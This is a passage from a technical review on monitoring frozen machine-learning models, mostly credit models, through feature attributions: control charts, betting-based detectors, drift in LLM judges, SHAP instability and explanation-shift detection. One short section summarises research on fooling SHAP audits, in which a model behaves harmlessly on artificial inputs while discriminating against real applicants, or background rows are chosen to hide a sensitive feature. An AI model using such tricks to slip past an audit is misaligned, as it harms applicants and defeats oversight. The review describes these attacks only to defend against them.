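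A multivariate chart is weaker when only one feature changes. With 50 independent features and no smoothing, $T^2$ averages 50 and has a standard deviation of 10. A jump of three standard deviations in one feature raises that average by only 9, which is hard to detect against the normal variation in $T^2$. Separate charts for each feature, with higher thresholds, detect such a jump better. $T^2$ also doesn't identify the feature responsible, so after an alarm Zhang and colleagues plot a separate EWMA chart for each component.

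### Why the published run lengths can mislead

The published run lengths assume independent, normally distributed values with a known mean and standard deviation. Attribution series rarely meet these conditions.

Successive batches tend to be similar, because the mix of applicants changes slowly. A marketing campaign aimed at students, for example, affects several weeks in a row. If each week's deviation carries over half of the previous week's, the variance of a long sum is three times as large as with independent values. A CUSUM is a sum, so it will cross its threshold far more often than the table implies. Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, deals with this by using the long-run variance, which adds to the ordinary variance the covariances between values at every distance in time:

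$$\sigma_{\text{lrv}}^2 = \sum_{t=-\infty}^{\infty} \mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon_t, \varepsilon_0)$$

Dependence is even harder to avoid with language models. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that monitoring should treat their interactions as one dependent process, because users react to earlier answers and tools feed results back into later prompts. A CUSUM on the turns of a conversation therefore needs control limits that account for that dependence.

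Seasons cause false alarms too. If the reference window covers only January to March, the Christmas shoppers who apply for cards in December will look like a shift. The window should cover at least a year, so that the operator can subtract the usual level for each month before charting. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding inputs to the model to account for the season, but that isn't possible with a frozen model.

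Skewed values make large deviations more common. Absolute attributions can't fall below zero, but a few unusual applicants can have very high ones. If the charted values followed an exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed, a three-sigma chart would give a false alarm about every 55 values instead of every 370. Averaging over a large batch removes most of the skew, but some batches are small. The fraud study samples up to 2,000 transactions a month and takes all cases when there are fewer, as often happens with fraud. A month with 50 fraud cases has more than six times the sampling noise of a month with 2,000, so it needs much wider limits.

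A short reference window makes the baseline uncertain. The mean of 16 independent batches has a standard error of a quarter of a standard deviation. According to SAS, an error of that size cuts the time between false alarms for the CUSUM with $h = 4$ from 168 steps to 74, because the error affects the chart like a real shift. The fraud study has only 21 months to audit after three months of training data, which is too short to check whether a chart gives one false alarm in 168 months.

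Setting limits directly from past data avoids assuming normality, but it requires a lot of data. To get a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, Zhang and colleagues set the limit at the 99.9th percentile of past $T^2$ values. Wu and Apley (2025), in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, tried this with 2,000 training points, half of them reserved for setting the limit, and got a false-alarm rate of over 6 in 100. They estimate that the method generally needs at least 10,000 points for the limit alone.

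Their solution is a nested bootstrap. They draw 100 samples with replacement from the training data and refit the model to each one. For each refitted model, they simulate 200 future streams from the points left out of its sample, and they set the limit from all the simulations. This kept the false-alarm rate close to 1 in 1,000 with the same 2,000 points. A monitor for a frozen model could skip the refitting and resample only the reference window. But the bootstrap treats the points as independent. To deal with autocorrelation, it would have to resample blocks of consecutive weeks, and a year of weekly batches contains few such blocks.

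### Changes large enough to matter

More data brings the opposite problem, because even trivial changes become statistically significant. If individual applicants' absolute attributions have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the mean of 100 applicants has a standard error of 0.12 points. With 10,000 applicants, the standard error falls to 0.012 points, so a change of 0.05 points in predicted risk, which no lender would investigate, is more than four standard errors. The drift tests on supply-chain models that Solozobov cited had the same problem.

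Heinrichs proposes testing for relevant deviations instead. The operator chooses a tolerance $\Delta$, and the null hypothesis becomes

$$H_0: |\mu(t) - \mu_0| \le \Delta$$

where $\mu(t)$ is the true level of the series at time $t$. An alarm requires the smoothed series to differ from the baseline by more than $\Delta$ plus a margin for noise. The margin shrinks as data accumulate but the tolerance doesn't, so a harmless change stays harmless however many applicants there are. The margin also accounts for autocorrelation and for the repeated checks over the monitoring period. In theory, the probability of any false alarm during that period stays below a chosen level if there are enough observations and the series changes smoothly. Heinrichs reports that the method also copes with abrupt changes.

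Heinrichs designed the test for measures of model quality such as accuracy, where a tolerance of one percentage point has an obvious meaning. The right tolerance for an attribution is less clear. Half a point of predicted risk is easy to explain to a credit officer, but a model may no longer be accurate even if every attribution has moved by less than that. A sensible starting point is the largest movement in past periods when the model performed well.

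### Betting against "nothing has changed"

A standard significance test with a 5% false alarm rate keeps that rate only if the analyst runs it once, at a time chosen in advance. A monitor repeats the test after every batch, so the chance of at least one false alarm keeps growing. Anytime-valid methods avoid this problem, and the most recent ones use a betting game.

Imagine a bettor who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the values in a series have fallen below their normal average $\mu_0$. After $n$ values, the bettor's wealth is

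$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 + \lambda_i(\mu_0 - x_i)\bigr)$$

The bettor must choose the stake $\lambda_i$ before seeing $x_i$. If the normal average is 0.5 and the stake is 1, a value of 0.4 raises the wealth by 10% and a value of 0.6 lowers it by 10%. As long as nothing has changed, no strategy increases the wealth on average, and the chance of it ever reaching 10 units is at most 10%, by an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. The monitor can therefore check the wealth after every value, for years, and raise an alarm at 10 units. If the values drop to 0.4 and stay there, the alarm comes after 25 values.

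A bettor who started years ago may have lost most of the money by the time something changes. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use a version in which a new bettor with 1 unit joins at every step, and the monitor tracks the total:

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda_t r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the monitored quantity minus its normal average. If that average is known exactly, raising the alarm when the total reaches 1,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 steps.

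The bettors may also change what they bet on, as long as they use only past data. A monitor could start with all 50 attributions and gradually concentrate on mortgage balances as they begin to drift, without raising the limit to allow for the other 49. Zhou and colleagues tested this on three real streams of text and images, including data from an AI system that writes clinical notes. The adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level.

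In practice, the normal average has to be estimated from a calibration set. The guarantee then holds only in the limit of a large set, although 30 observations were enough for good control in the paper's experiments. The method also assumes independent observations, so autocorrelated attributions are as much of a problem for it as for a CUSUM.

### Has the system changed, or the judge?

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested a betting detector on a common problem with language models. Many companies use a second model, the judge, to score their product's answers, and treat a falling score as a sign that the product has got worse. The score can also fall when the product hasn't changed, if the judge's supplier has updated the judge without telling anyone.

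Li's solution uses 200 anchors, which are answers that people have already scored. After every fifth item in the live stream, the current judge rescores one anchor, and a betting detector tracks the difference between its score and the human one. The anchors and their human scores never change, so a lasting change in the difference must come from the judge.

Li compared detectors on the anchor scores from 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items, using answers from an AI assistant in one set of experiments and text summaries in the other. A rolling z-test at the 5% level, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm on 75% of the drift-free streams of assistant answers and 67% of the drift-free streams of summaries. In the streams where the judge changed, 16 of 60 alarms for the assistant answers came before the change. The betting detector raised false alarms on only 3% of the drift-free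 streams.

Li calls the z-test the industry default, but a badly chosen control chart would be no better. Each stream contains about 240 anchor scores, and over that many values a two-sided CUSUM with an average run length of 168 has roughly a 76% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep the chance of any false alarm low, an operator needs an average run length many times longer than the monitoring period.

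A Page-Hinkley test with properly calibrated limits kept false alarms low, at 8% for assistant answers and 3% for summaries, but it missed most cases of a subtle, real change. The change was a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Page-Hinkley detected it in 8% of assistant-answer streams and 40% of summary streams, compared with 97% and 83% for the betting detector. Detection was still slow, with a median delay of about 500 items, or 100 anchor scores. It also depended on the number of anchors. With 50 anchors and a score after every twentieth item, the betting detector found the change in only 7% of streams.

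Li runs a second betting detector on the product's scores to decide whether the judge or the system has changed. The verdict is "judge" if the anchor detector raises an alarm before the product detector or within a set number of items after it, and "system" if only the product detector raises an alarm in that time. Li tested this by telling the judge to score more strictly, which lowered the product's scores. With a window of 50 items, the verdict was wrongly "system" in 29 of 120 runs on the assistant answers. A window of 300 items reduced this to 10 because the anchor detector had more time to raise an alarm.

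The remaining 110 runs are less reassuring than they seem, because Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict even when the product had also got worse, as it had in half of the 120 runs. A company that stopped investigating after a "judge" verdict would miss that decline, so it should fix or replace the judge and then score the product's recent answers again.

A probe set can do the same job for attributions, because new applicants can't affect it. Nobody knows the correct attributions, so there are no human scores to compare with, but the values recorded at launch are enough to detect a change. With a frozen model, a fixed baseline and an exact attribution method, recomputed attributions should match the stored values to the last digit, and any difference is grounds for an alarm. Methods that rely on random sampling give slightly different values on each run, so with these methods even the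 probe set needs control limits.

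## How unstable attribution methods cause false alarms

An attribution method causes false alarms when its results vary in ways they didn't during the reference window, for example because of a new sample of background data, a retrained model or a software upgrade. If differences between runs were already there during the reference window, the alarm limits allow for them, and their only effect is that the monitor detects real changes more slowly.

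### Sampling error

An exact calculation needs every subset of the features, so general-purpose software usually works from a sample of the subsets. KernelSHAP, the best-known such method, runs the model on a few hundred or a few thousand subsets and fits a weighted regression to the outputs. *Shapley Values* (2025), an analysis of such sampling, proves that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of subsets, so halving the error takes four times as many subsets. If the features contribute separately, as in a linear model, the estimate is exact once the sample contains enough different subsets, so the noise comes from interactions between features.

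On a chart, this noise looks like extra jitter around the same level. If the software draws new subsets for each applicant, the errors average out, so an error of 1 point per applicant becomes 0.1 points in the average for a batch of 100.

Noise also inflates the mean absolute attribution. Suppose a feature's true attribution is close to zero for everyone and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The mean absolute attribution will then be about 0.4 points, however large the batch. If an engineer quadruples the number of subsets, the noise halves and the series drops to 0.2 points. The drop triggers an alarm even though the attributions are now more accurate. Switching to another algorithm can have the same effect. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) reports that, with enough model evaluations, the errors of two good estimators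 can differ by several orders of magnitude.

### The choice of background data

The software fills in the features outside a subset with values from the background, a sample of past cases that represents the baseline population. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows that the resulting Shapley value is an average of simpler attributions, each comparing the applicant with a single background row.

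That average can be very uncertain. Merrick and Taly explained a bike-rental model's prediction of 210 rentals in a certain hour. With 100 random background rows, the hour of the day had an attribution of −10 rentals, with a 95% interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set as background, the interval narrowed to 0.0–5.1. Yet the official KernelSHAP software warned users who supplied more than 100 rows.

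Software usually compares every applicant in a batch with the same background rows, so they all share the same error, and a larger batch doesn't average it out. For a batch of $n$ applicants and a background of $K$ rows, the variance of the mean signed attribution is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar\phi) \approx \frac{\sigma_x^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{K}$$

Here $\sigma_x$ is the spread of true attributions among applicants and $\sigma_e$ is the estimator noise for one applicant. The last term uses $\sigma_b$, which measures how much the batch's average attribution varies when the background is one row and that row changes. For the feature with weight 2 in the linear example, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_b$ are both 2 points. Suppose that interactions add estimator noise of 1 point. With 100 background rows, the standard errors in points are:

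| Applicants in the batch | Input sampling | Estimator noise | Shared background error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Using a hundred times as many applicants cuts the total by only a third. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) found a similar pattern in a related problem, where the choice of data sample contributed more variance than the sampling of orderings. The variance from the choice of data sample fell in proportion to the number of data samples.

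If the operator keeps the same 100 background rows throughout, the shared error is a constant offset, which raises no alarm because the reference window contains it too. But if someone draws a new background, for example in a quarterly refresh, the level jumps by about 0.28 points, the typical difference between two such draws. With batches of 100 applicants, that is 1.3 standard errors of the ordinary weekly variation, and a CUSUM would probably raise a false alarm within two months. With batches of 10,000, the same jump is more than 12 standard errors, so the false alarm comes at once.

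Mean absolute attributions are less affected by this. If the feature has a symmetric distribution, the offset raises the absolute values for some applicants and lowers them for others, and the two effects nearly cancel. With a strongly skewed distribution, such as an exponential one, about a quarter of the jump remains, which is still several standard errors in a batch of 10,000.

### Explanation multiplicity in SHAP

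In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much the explanation of a single prediction changes between runs. They used four datasets: German Credit (988 applicants, 16 features), Diabetes (392 patients, 8 features), ACS Income (45,960 people from a US census survey, 8 features) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers, 10 features). They trained decision trees, random forests, XGBoost models (boosted trees) and two kinds of neural network on each dataset. They then explained every held-out case five times with 100 background rows and compared all ten pairs of runs. Between runs, they either changed the explainer's seed and kept the same model, or retrained the model and kept the explainer's settings.

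Random explanations simulated with two null models give a scale for judging whether two explanations differ by a lot. A Dirichlet model sets the scale for distances between sets of attributions by dividing a total attribution of 0.4 among the features at random, around a typical pattern. A Mallows model sets the scale for differences in rank by making two slightly scrambled copies of one feature ranking.

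The distances between runs almost never exceeded the Dirichlet threshold, but the feature rankings looked much less stable. For the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, the top three features changed in 24% of comparisons on ACS Income, 28% on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. On Give Me Some Credit, even the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons.

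Much of the contrast comes from the thresholds. By the formula in the paper, the distance threshold for Give Me Some Credit is about 0.125, while an explanation with a random background was typically only 0.006 to 0.010 away from one that used all the training data. But the ranking threshold is so low that any change in the top three exceeds it. The null models therefore add little here. Attributions moved by about one percentage point of predicted risk, and features with similar attributions swapped ranks.

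Feature rankings averaged over a batch are steadier than rankings from single explanations, so they are better for a monitor to chart. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) compared rankings averaged over 50, 100 and 300 cases with rankings averaged over up to 600, and found that the rankings were already stable at the smaller sizes.

Using more background rows made the top three features more stable. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three changed in 19% of comparisons, down from 49%, when Hwang and colleagues used 1,600 rows. On Diabetes, the changes disappeared once the background contained all 313 training cases. On German Credit, the top three still changed in 9–13% of comparisons for the neural networks even with all the training data, at least partly because KernelSHAP sampled only 1,024 of the 65,536 feature subsets. An earlier paper, *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022),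 likewise recommends the largest background that the operator's computing resources allow.

K-means sorts the training data into, say, 100 clusters and uses one representative of each as the background, which takes less computation than using every row. SHAP displays a warning recommending K-means even for a background of only 891 rows, as the documentation of Contextual AI, an explanation toolkit, shows. Hwang and colleagues found that K-means greatly reduced the variation between runs, but the explanations often differed from those that used all the training data. With decision trees on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed in 89% of comparisons, against 6% when the background was a random sample of rows. The neural-network results are harder to interpret because some networks gave slightly different outputs in the two sets of runs.

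Summarizing the background data with K-means can bias attributions, because each representative leaves out the spread within its cluster and a nonlinear model's average output depends on that spread. Suppose the model is $f = x^2$ and $x$ is −1, 0 and 1 equally often in the background. The average output is 2/3, so an applicant with $x = 1$ gets an attribution of 1/3. If K-means replaces all three values with 0, the average output is 0 and the attribution is 1 on every run. A monitor can tolerate this offset if it stays constant, but switching from random rows to K-means would shift the whole series.

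### Correlated features and retraining

Retraining can move attributions much more than rerunning the explainer does. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.98, and the old model is $2x_1$ while the new one is $2x_2$. The models' outputs have a standard deviation of 2 and typically differ by 0.4. But the first feature's mean absolute attribution falls from 1.60 to zero, and the second's rises from zero to 1.60. A chart of these attributions over time would show the two series jumping in opposite directions on the day of the update.

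In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) measured how often pairs of features swapped order in importance, using medical data with 30 features of breast tumours. They trained 50 XGBoost models on the same data with different random seeds, and 102 of the 435 pairs swapped order in more than 10% of the models. With 20 neural networks, 380 pairs did. When they reran KernelSHAP 20 times on a single network, with a new background of 50 rows each time, only 47 pairs swapped that often. Backgrounds of 200 rows reduced that to 18. Hwang and colleagues also found that retraining usually had more effect than the explainer on their two small datasets, but the explainer had more effect on the two large ones.

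Correlation alone doesn't cause swaps. Caraker and colleagues found none among the correlated features in 32,581 Lending Club loans, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. Rare outcomes made the problem worse. In simulated data, the number of unstable pairs rose from 7 of 20 with equal classes to all 20 with one positive case for every five negative ones, and defaults are usually rarer than that.

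They also prove that if equally good models can rank two features in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and free of ties. A faithful ranking has to change whenever retraining reverses the order of the two features in the model. The theorem doesn't affect a frozen model, which has only one order.

Small changes can also build up. In a simulation with 50 rounds of retraining, the rank correlation with the first model's ranking fell to 0.65 by round 10 and 0.18 by round 31, then rose to 0.42. The simulation added 5% noise to the data in every round, so some of that drift may reflect a real change in what the models learned.

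### Software and settings

When the attributions of many features jump on the same day, the cause may be the explainer itself. A switch between two variants of Shapley values, which treat absent features differently, can produce such a jump. According to the SHAP documentation, both variants are available for tree models, but only one requires a background dataset, and the default setting is "auto". An engineer who keeps the default but starts supplying a background dataset could change the method by accident.

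Upgrades can change defaults too. The Contextual AI documentation also warns that a coming version of SHAP will keep only ten features per explanation by default. With a 50-feature model, at least 40 attributions for every applicant would then be exactly zero. The ten selected features can also change between runs. Hwang and colleagues used this setting on heart data with 278 features, and two runs on the same patient typically shared only about five of their ten features. Bug fixes are a milder risk. SHAP's *Release notes* for version 0.51.0, from March 2026, list a fix for tree explanations that returned no valid number when the background dataset was small.

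The order of the data can also cause false alarms. For example, relabelling the nodes of a graph does not change the graph, but it can look like a change if the monitor compares attributions position by position.

### Attacks and impossibility results

Doubts about the stability of attributions go back to work on images. In 2017, Amirata Ghorbani, Abubakar Abid and James Zou made tiny changes to images that left a network's prediction the same but greatly changed its saliency map, which shows the most influential pixels. A year later, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random ones. Some saliency methods still produced almost the same map, so a monitor that used one of them would miss even a completely broken model.

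Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues later documented how often different attribution methods disagree about the same prediction. That disagreement affects a monitor only if someone switches methods, but the disagreement between reruns that Hwang and colleagues found can affect any monitor that relies on sampling.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows that dishonest developers can also manipulate explanations. Both methods run the model on artificial inputs, which often look unlike real ones. A model can therefore discriminate against real applicants but apply a harmless rule whenever it detects an artificial input. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. However, *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) shows that developers can manipulate SHAP without changing the model, by choosing which background rows it uses. In a simulated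 fairness audit, this reduced the attribution of a sensitive feature without being detected.

If the manipulation starts after the reference window, the chart shows a sudden drop in the sensitive feature's attribution. If it was there from the start, the chart stays flat, so missed alarms are the greater danger. Someone other than the model's developer should choose the background data and keep a copy.

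Attributions can mislead even when they are exact and have not been manipulated. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. They prove that two flexible models can have the same attributions for an applicant but respond in opposite ways to a small change in income. Two models can also behave identically around that applicant but have different attributions, which would cause a false alarm.

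An example with one feature and one background case shows how a false alarm can arise. The old model predicts a risk of 10% for the background case and 26% for the applicant, so the feature's attribution is 16 points. Retraining raises the prediction for the background case to 20% and leaves predictions near the applicant unchanged. The attribution falls to 6 points, although nobody like this applicant gets a different decision.

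The theorem describes what can happen but not how often ordinary retraining causes it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly instead of relying on attributions. For example, after every update, a lender could raise each stored applicant's income by 10% and compare the resulting change in score with the change under the old model.

### Which remedies work

Exact methods, such as TreeSHAP for tree models, remove the sampling error. Hwang and colleagues used sampling methods even for trees, so their figures for tree models don't apply to a lender that uses TreeSHAP. But TreeSHAP's values are exact only for a given background, so changing the background still causes a jump in the attributions. One version of TreeSHAP needs no separate background because it uses the number of training cases that went down each branch. The model stores those numbers, so every retraining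 replaces the background. Exact methods don't help with correlated features either. Caraker and colleagues used TreeSHAP for their XGBoost models and still found the problem.

Fixing the random seed does not always make attributions repeatable. Hwang and colleagues found that when KernelSHAP sampled subsets, the seed meant to control that sampling had no effect. An operator should run the explainer twice and check that the results match. Storing the background rows is also safer than storing the seed that selected them.

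Another option is to draw separate background rows for each applicant from a large stored pool. The errors are then independent, so their average shrinks as the batch grows. In the example with 10,000 applicants and 100 rows each, the background error falls from 0.20 points to 0.002 with the same number of model evaluations.

A null test measures the remaining noise. The operator runs the explainer repeatedly on a probe set while the model stays the same, varying everything that might vary in use, such as seeds and background rows. Twenty runs are enough to estimate the standard deviation, but not to set limits from the extremes, because another run on the unchanged model has a 2 in 21 chance of falling outside the range of the first twenty. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 cases. At that rate, twenty runs on 500 stored applicants would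 take a little over a day.

Alarm limits should also include the estimator noise. The spread of the estimated attributions within a batch reflects both this noise and the differences between applicants, so dividing it by $\sqrt{n}$ covers the first two terms of the variance. This calculation leaves out the shared background error, which the operator has to measure by redrawing the background. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) gives bootstrap estimates of the noise in each attribution. *SIM-Shapley* (2025) continues sampling until the largest standard error is small compared with the range of the attributions, which would help keep the noise level similar from month to month.

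When a change of background is planned, it is better to recompute the reference window with the new background and restart the chart than to widen the limits. In the example with 100 rows, limits wide enough to absorb the jump would be about 0.85 points either side and would hide many real changes.

After retraining, charting each correlated group is more useful than charting each feature. The monitor adds up the group's signed attributions for each applicant before taking absolute values. In the example with $2x_1$ and $2x_2$, the group's total stays at 1.60.

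Caraker and colleagues prefer to train at least 25 models and average their attributions. In simulated data, this reduced swaps within a group to below 1%, but for the most unstable pair in the tumour data, 30% remained. The average describes 25 models, while the lender uses only one. Caraker and colleagues also suggest a quick check with five models, which treats an order as reliable if the two features' average attributions differ by at least 1.96 standard errors. By their formula, a pair that just passes would still swap in about 19% of retrained models.

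Some false alarms remain even with a frozen model, an exact method, a fixed background and unchanged software. The mix of applicants still changes, and many of those changes don't reduce accuracy. Better measurement can't remove these alarms, because the attributions really have changed.

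## Experiments with injected shifts in tabular data

To test a monitor, researchers often take an ordinary dataset and change part of it. They know what changed and by how much, so they can check whether the attributions moved when they should have. This approach is weak because the researchers also choose the changes, and most have chosen ones that a monitor ought to detect.

### Early work on data streams

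The idea goes back at least to 2018, when Jaka Demšar and Zoran Bosnić proposed computing attributions at regular intervals and treating a growing difference between them as a sign of concept drift. In one example from *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (Haug, Braun and colleagues, 2022), a logistic regression was learning to predict how 315 people would do on the items of an IQ test. The attributions changed drastically between the test's four blocks of tasks. For instance, the task number got a larger negative attribution in the later, harder blocks.

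These models updated their parameters with every new labelled case, so their attributions could reflect a concept shift. But a company that gets labels this quickly can chart the model's errors instead. The results don't apply to a lender with a frozen model and a nine-month wait for outcomes.

Haug and colleagues developed CDLEEDS to detect which stored explanations were out of date. Attributions sum to the prediction minus a baseline, so the method can test for a change in that difference without computing any attributions. It groups similar cases and uses a t-test to compare the older and newer halves of each group's recent data. On four datasets, this cut the number of recomputations by 56% to 96%, and the stored attributions stayed close to the true ones. However, a test of the sum can't detect changes in individual attributions that offset each other.

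### Telling old attributions from new ones

The best-known method for frozen models is the explanation shift detector, which Carlos Mougan Navarro and several colleagues developed between 2022 and 2025. They define explanation shift as a difference between the distribution of attributions on the training data and the distribution on new data:

$$d\bigl(S(f, D_{\text{train}}),\; S(f, D_{\text{new}})\bigr)$$

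Here $S(f, D)$ is the set of attribution vectors that model $f$ produces on dataset $D$, and $d$ is some measure of distance between distributions.

To measure the distance, they train a second model to tell old attributions from new ones. The procedure in the thesis by Mougan Navarro has four steps:

1. Compute attributions for a held-out validation set from the same source as the training data, and label them 0.
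2. Compute attributions for the new data, and label them 1.
3. Train a classifier, usually a logistic regression, to predict the label from the attributions.
4. Measure the classifier's AUC on cases it was not trained on. The AUC is the probability that it gives a random new case a higher score than a random old one.

An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, so it has found no shift. If the AUC is higher, the classifier's coefficients indicate which features' attributions have changed.

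The method has two clear strengths in simple cases. In one experiment, the target depended on $X_1$ and $X_2$ but not on $X_3$, and Mougan Navarro raised every value of $X_3$ by 1. A statistical test on the inputs flagged the change, but tests on the predictions and attributions did not, which is correct because the model did not rely on $X_3$. In another, the model was $f = x_1 + x_2$, and $X_1$ moved from the range 0–1 to 1–2 while $X_2$ moved from 1–2 to 0–1. Both attributions changed, although the distribution of predictions stayed the same. However, charts of the two inputs would also have shown the swap, and the model's accuracy did not change.

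### Would a separate chart for each feature catch a changed correlation?

The main argument for the method concerns a change that separate charts of the inputs can't detect. Two independent features become correlated, with correlation $\rho$, while their averages and spreads stay the same. Mougan Navarro derives the Shapley values for a linear model $f = ax_1 + bx_2$ and concludes that these values change even though each input's distribution does not.

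The derivation uses the variant of Shapley values that varies the remaining features in keeping with the fixed ones. If both features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected value of $x_2$ given $x_1$ is $\rho x_1$. Fixing $x_1$ first therefore gives an average output of $(a + b\rho)x_1$, and fixing $x_2$ first gives $(b + a\rho)x_2$. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1 = ax_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}(bx_1 - ax_2)$$

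With $a = b = 1$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the attribution goes from $x_1$ to $1.1x_1 - 0.1x_2$, and its standard deviation rises by about 8%. But this happens only because the explainer uses the new correlation. A monitor with a fixed baseline would keep computing $\phi_1 = x_1$, and the distribution of $x_1$ hasn't changed. Separate charts of each feature's attribution would therefore miss the change, as the input charts do.

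Logistic regression on both attributions would miss this shift too. Both are symmetric around zero in the old and new data, so no weighted sum of the two tends to be higher in the new data. A classifier that can use interactions between features, such as a small decision tree, could detect the shift. So could a chart of the variance of the predictions, which rises from 2 to 2.4.

The experiment that accompanies the derivation uses a different model, and the separate charts do work there. Mougan Navarro trained gradient-boosted trees on a target of $X_1 X_2$ plus a little noise, then raised the correlation from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 samples from each distribution, Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests found no difference in either input (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60). For the attributions, the p-values were below $10^{-147}$.

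The p-values are so small partly because the samples are huge, but the effect is real. If the model has learned the product exactly and the baseline is the original data, each feature's Shapley value is $x_1x_2/2$. The average of $x_1x_2$ equals the correlation, so the mean attribution of each feature rises from 0 to 0.1. With batches of 100 cases, this is a shift of about two standard errors, which a CUSUM with $h = 4$ would detect in three or four batches.

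That only works with signed attributions. Most monitors use the mean absolute attribution, which rises from 0.318 to 0.325, less than a fifth of a standard error. A card issuer tracking that mean would wait a very long time for an alarm.

A chart of the average prediction would work as well as the signed attributions here, because each attribution is half the prediction. Attributions have an advantage when something else adds variation to the output. In another experiment, Mougan Navarro added an independent feature $X_3$ to the target. The average prediction moves by only 1.4 standard errors, while the attributions of $X_1$ and $X_2$ still move by two. Detecting the change with attributions would therefore take half as much data as with the average prediction.

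Attributions can also miss a change that is visible in the predictions. Mougan Navarro proves this in a chapter on fairness, with an example that works equally well for drift. The model is $f = x_1 - x_2$, where both features are either 0 or 1. In the old data, exactly one of them is always 1, and in the new data, they are always equal. Each feature is still 1 half the time, so neither attribution chart changes. But the predictions, which used to be 1 or −1, are now always 0.

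### How the detector compares with simpler monitors

Mougan Navarro also increased the shifts gradually and calculated how closely each monitor's score followed the size of the shift. In the first column below, the shift is the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the model with the added feature. In the other two, the task is to predict income from census records, and the shift is the share of people from an ethnic group that was missing from the training data.

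| Monitor | Changed correlation | New group, logistic regression | New group, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests on the inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Classifier on the inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Distance between predictions (Wasserstein) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on the predictions | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Ranking of features by attribution | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Classifier on the attributions | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

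The classifier on attributions is the only monitor that does very well in every column, but the Wasserstein distance between predictions comes close and needs no attributions. When the shift was a new group, simple tests on the inputs did equally well. The classifier on inputs scored only 0.18, as one would expect from logistic regression, which can't detect a change in correlation. A more flexible classifier might have done much better.

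Feature ranking, the measure that Nigenda and colleagues built into Amazon's monitor, did worst overall. Mougan Navarro attributes this to the information lost in ranking.

These correlations measure how steadily a score rises with the size of the shift, but an operator needs to know how soon the score crosses a limit that it rarely crosses by chance. The AUC doesn't come with such a limit, and its level depends on both the deployed model and the detector. For one fixed shift in the census data, the AUC ranged across detectors from 0.52 to 0.55 when the deployed model was a decision tree and from 0.57 to 0.63 when it was a ridge regression. An operator would have to set the limit separately for each pair of deployed model and detector by running the detector on batches with no shift.

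The most realistic tests used models trained on 2014 census data from California and applied them to 2018 data from every state and Puerto Rico. As expected, California in 2018 looked most like the original data. In the income task, Puerto Rico looked least like it, mainly because of place of birth. The results for predicting commutes of over 20 minutes are harder to trust because two sources disagree. The 2023 version of *Explanation Shift* reports Puerto Rico as the most unusual place and citizenship as the leading feature. The thesis describes the same task, training data and types of model, but reports Kansas as the most unusual, with place of birth, race and working hours among the leading features.

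### Does a shift in attributions mean worse predictions?

The first version of *Explanation Shift*, from 2022, presented the method as a better way to detect changes in predictive performance than monitoring inputs or predictions, a position Mougan Navarro and his colleagues later changed. Its experiments tested only whether distributions differed and didn't measure performance. Its example of concept shift compared a model trained on the old relation with one trained on the new. The attributions changed because of the retraining and would have stayed the same for a frozen model.

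By 2023 the paper no longer made this claim. The later versions describe explanation shift as an indicator of changes in how a model interacts with its data, and they acknowledge that it can't predict a loss of performance. The thesis adds that other label-free methods have the same limitation unless they make assumptions, such as that no concept shift occurs. This conclusion is right, but it means the method offers much less than a lender would want.

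In *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) make a similar criticism of commercial attribution monitors, arguing that nobody has established when a change in attributions reliably signals a loss of performance. Looking for features that are both important and shifted doesn't solve the problem, because the model may still perform well under that shift. Attributions can also become unreliable on unusual data, which is when the operator needs them.

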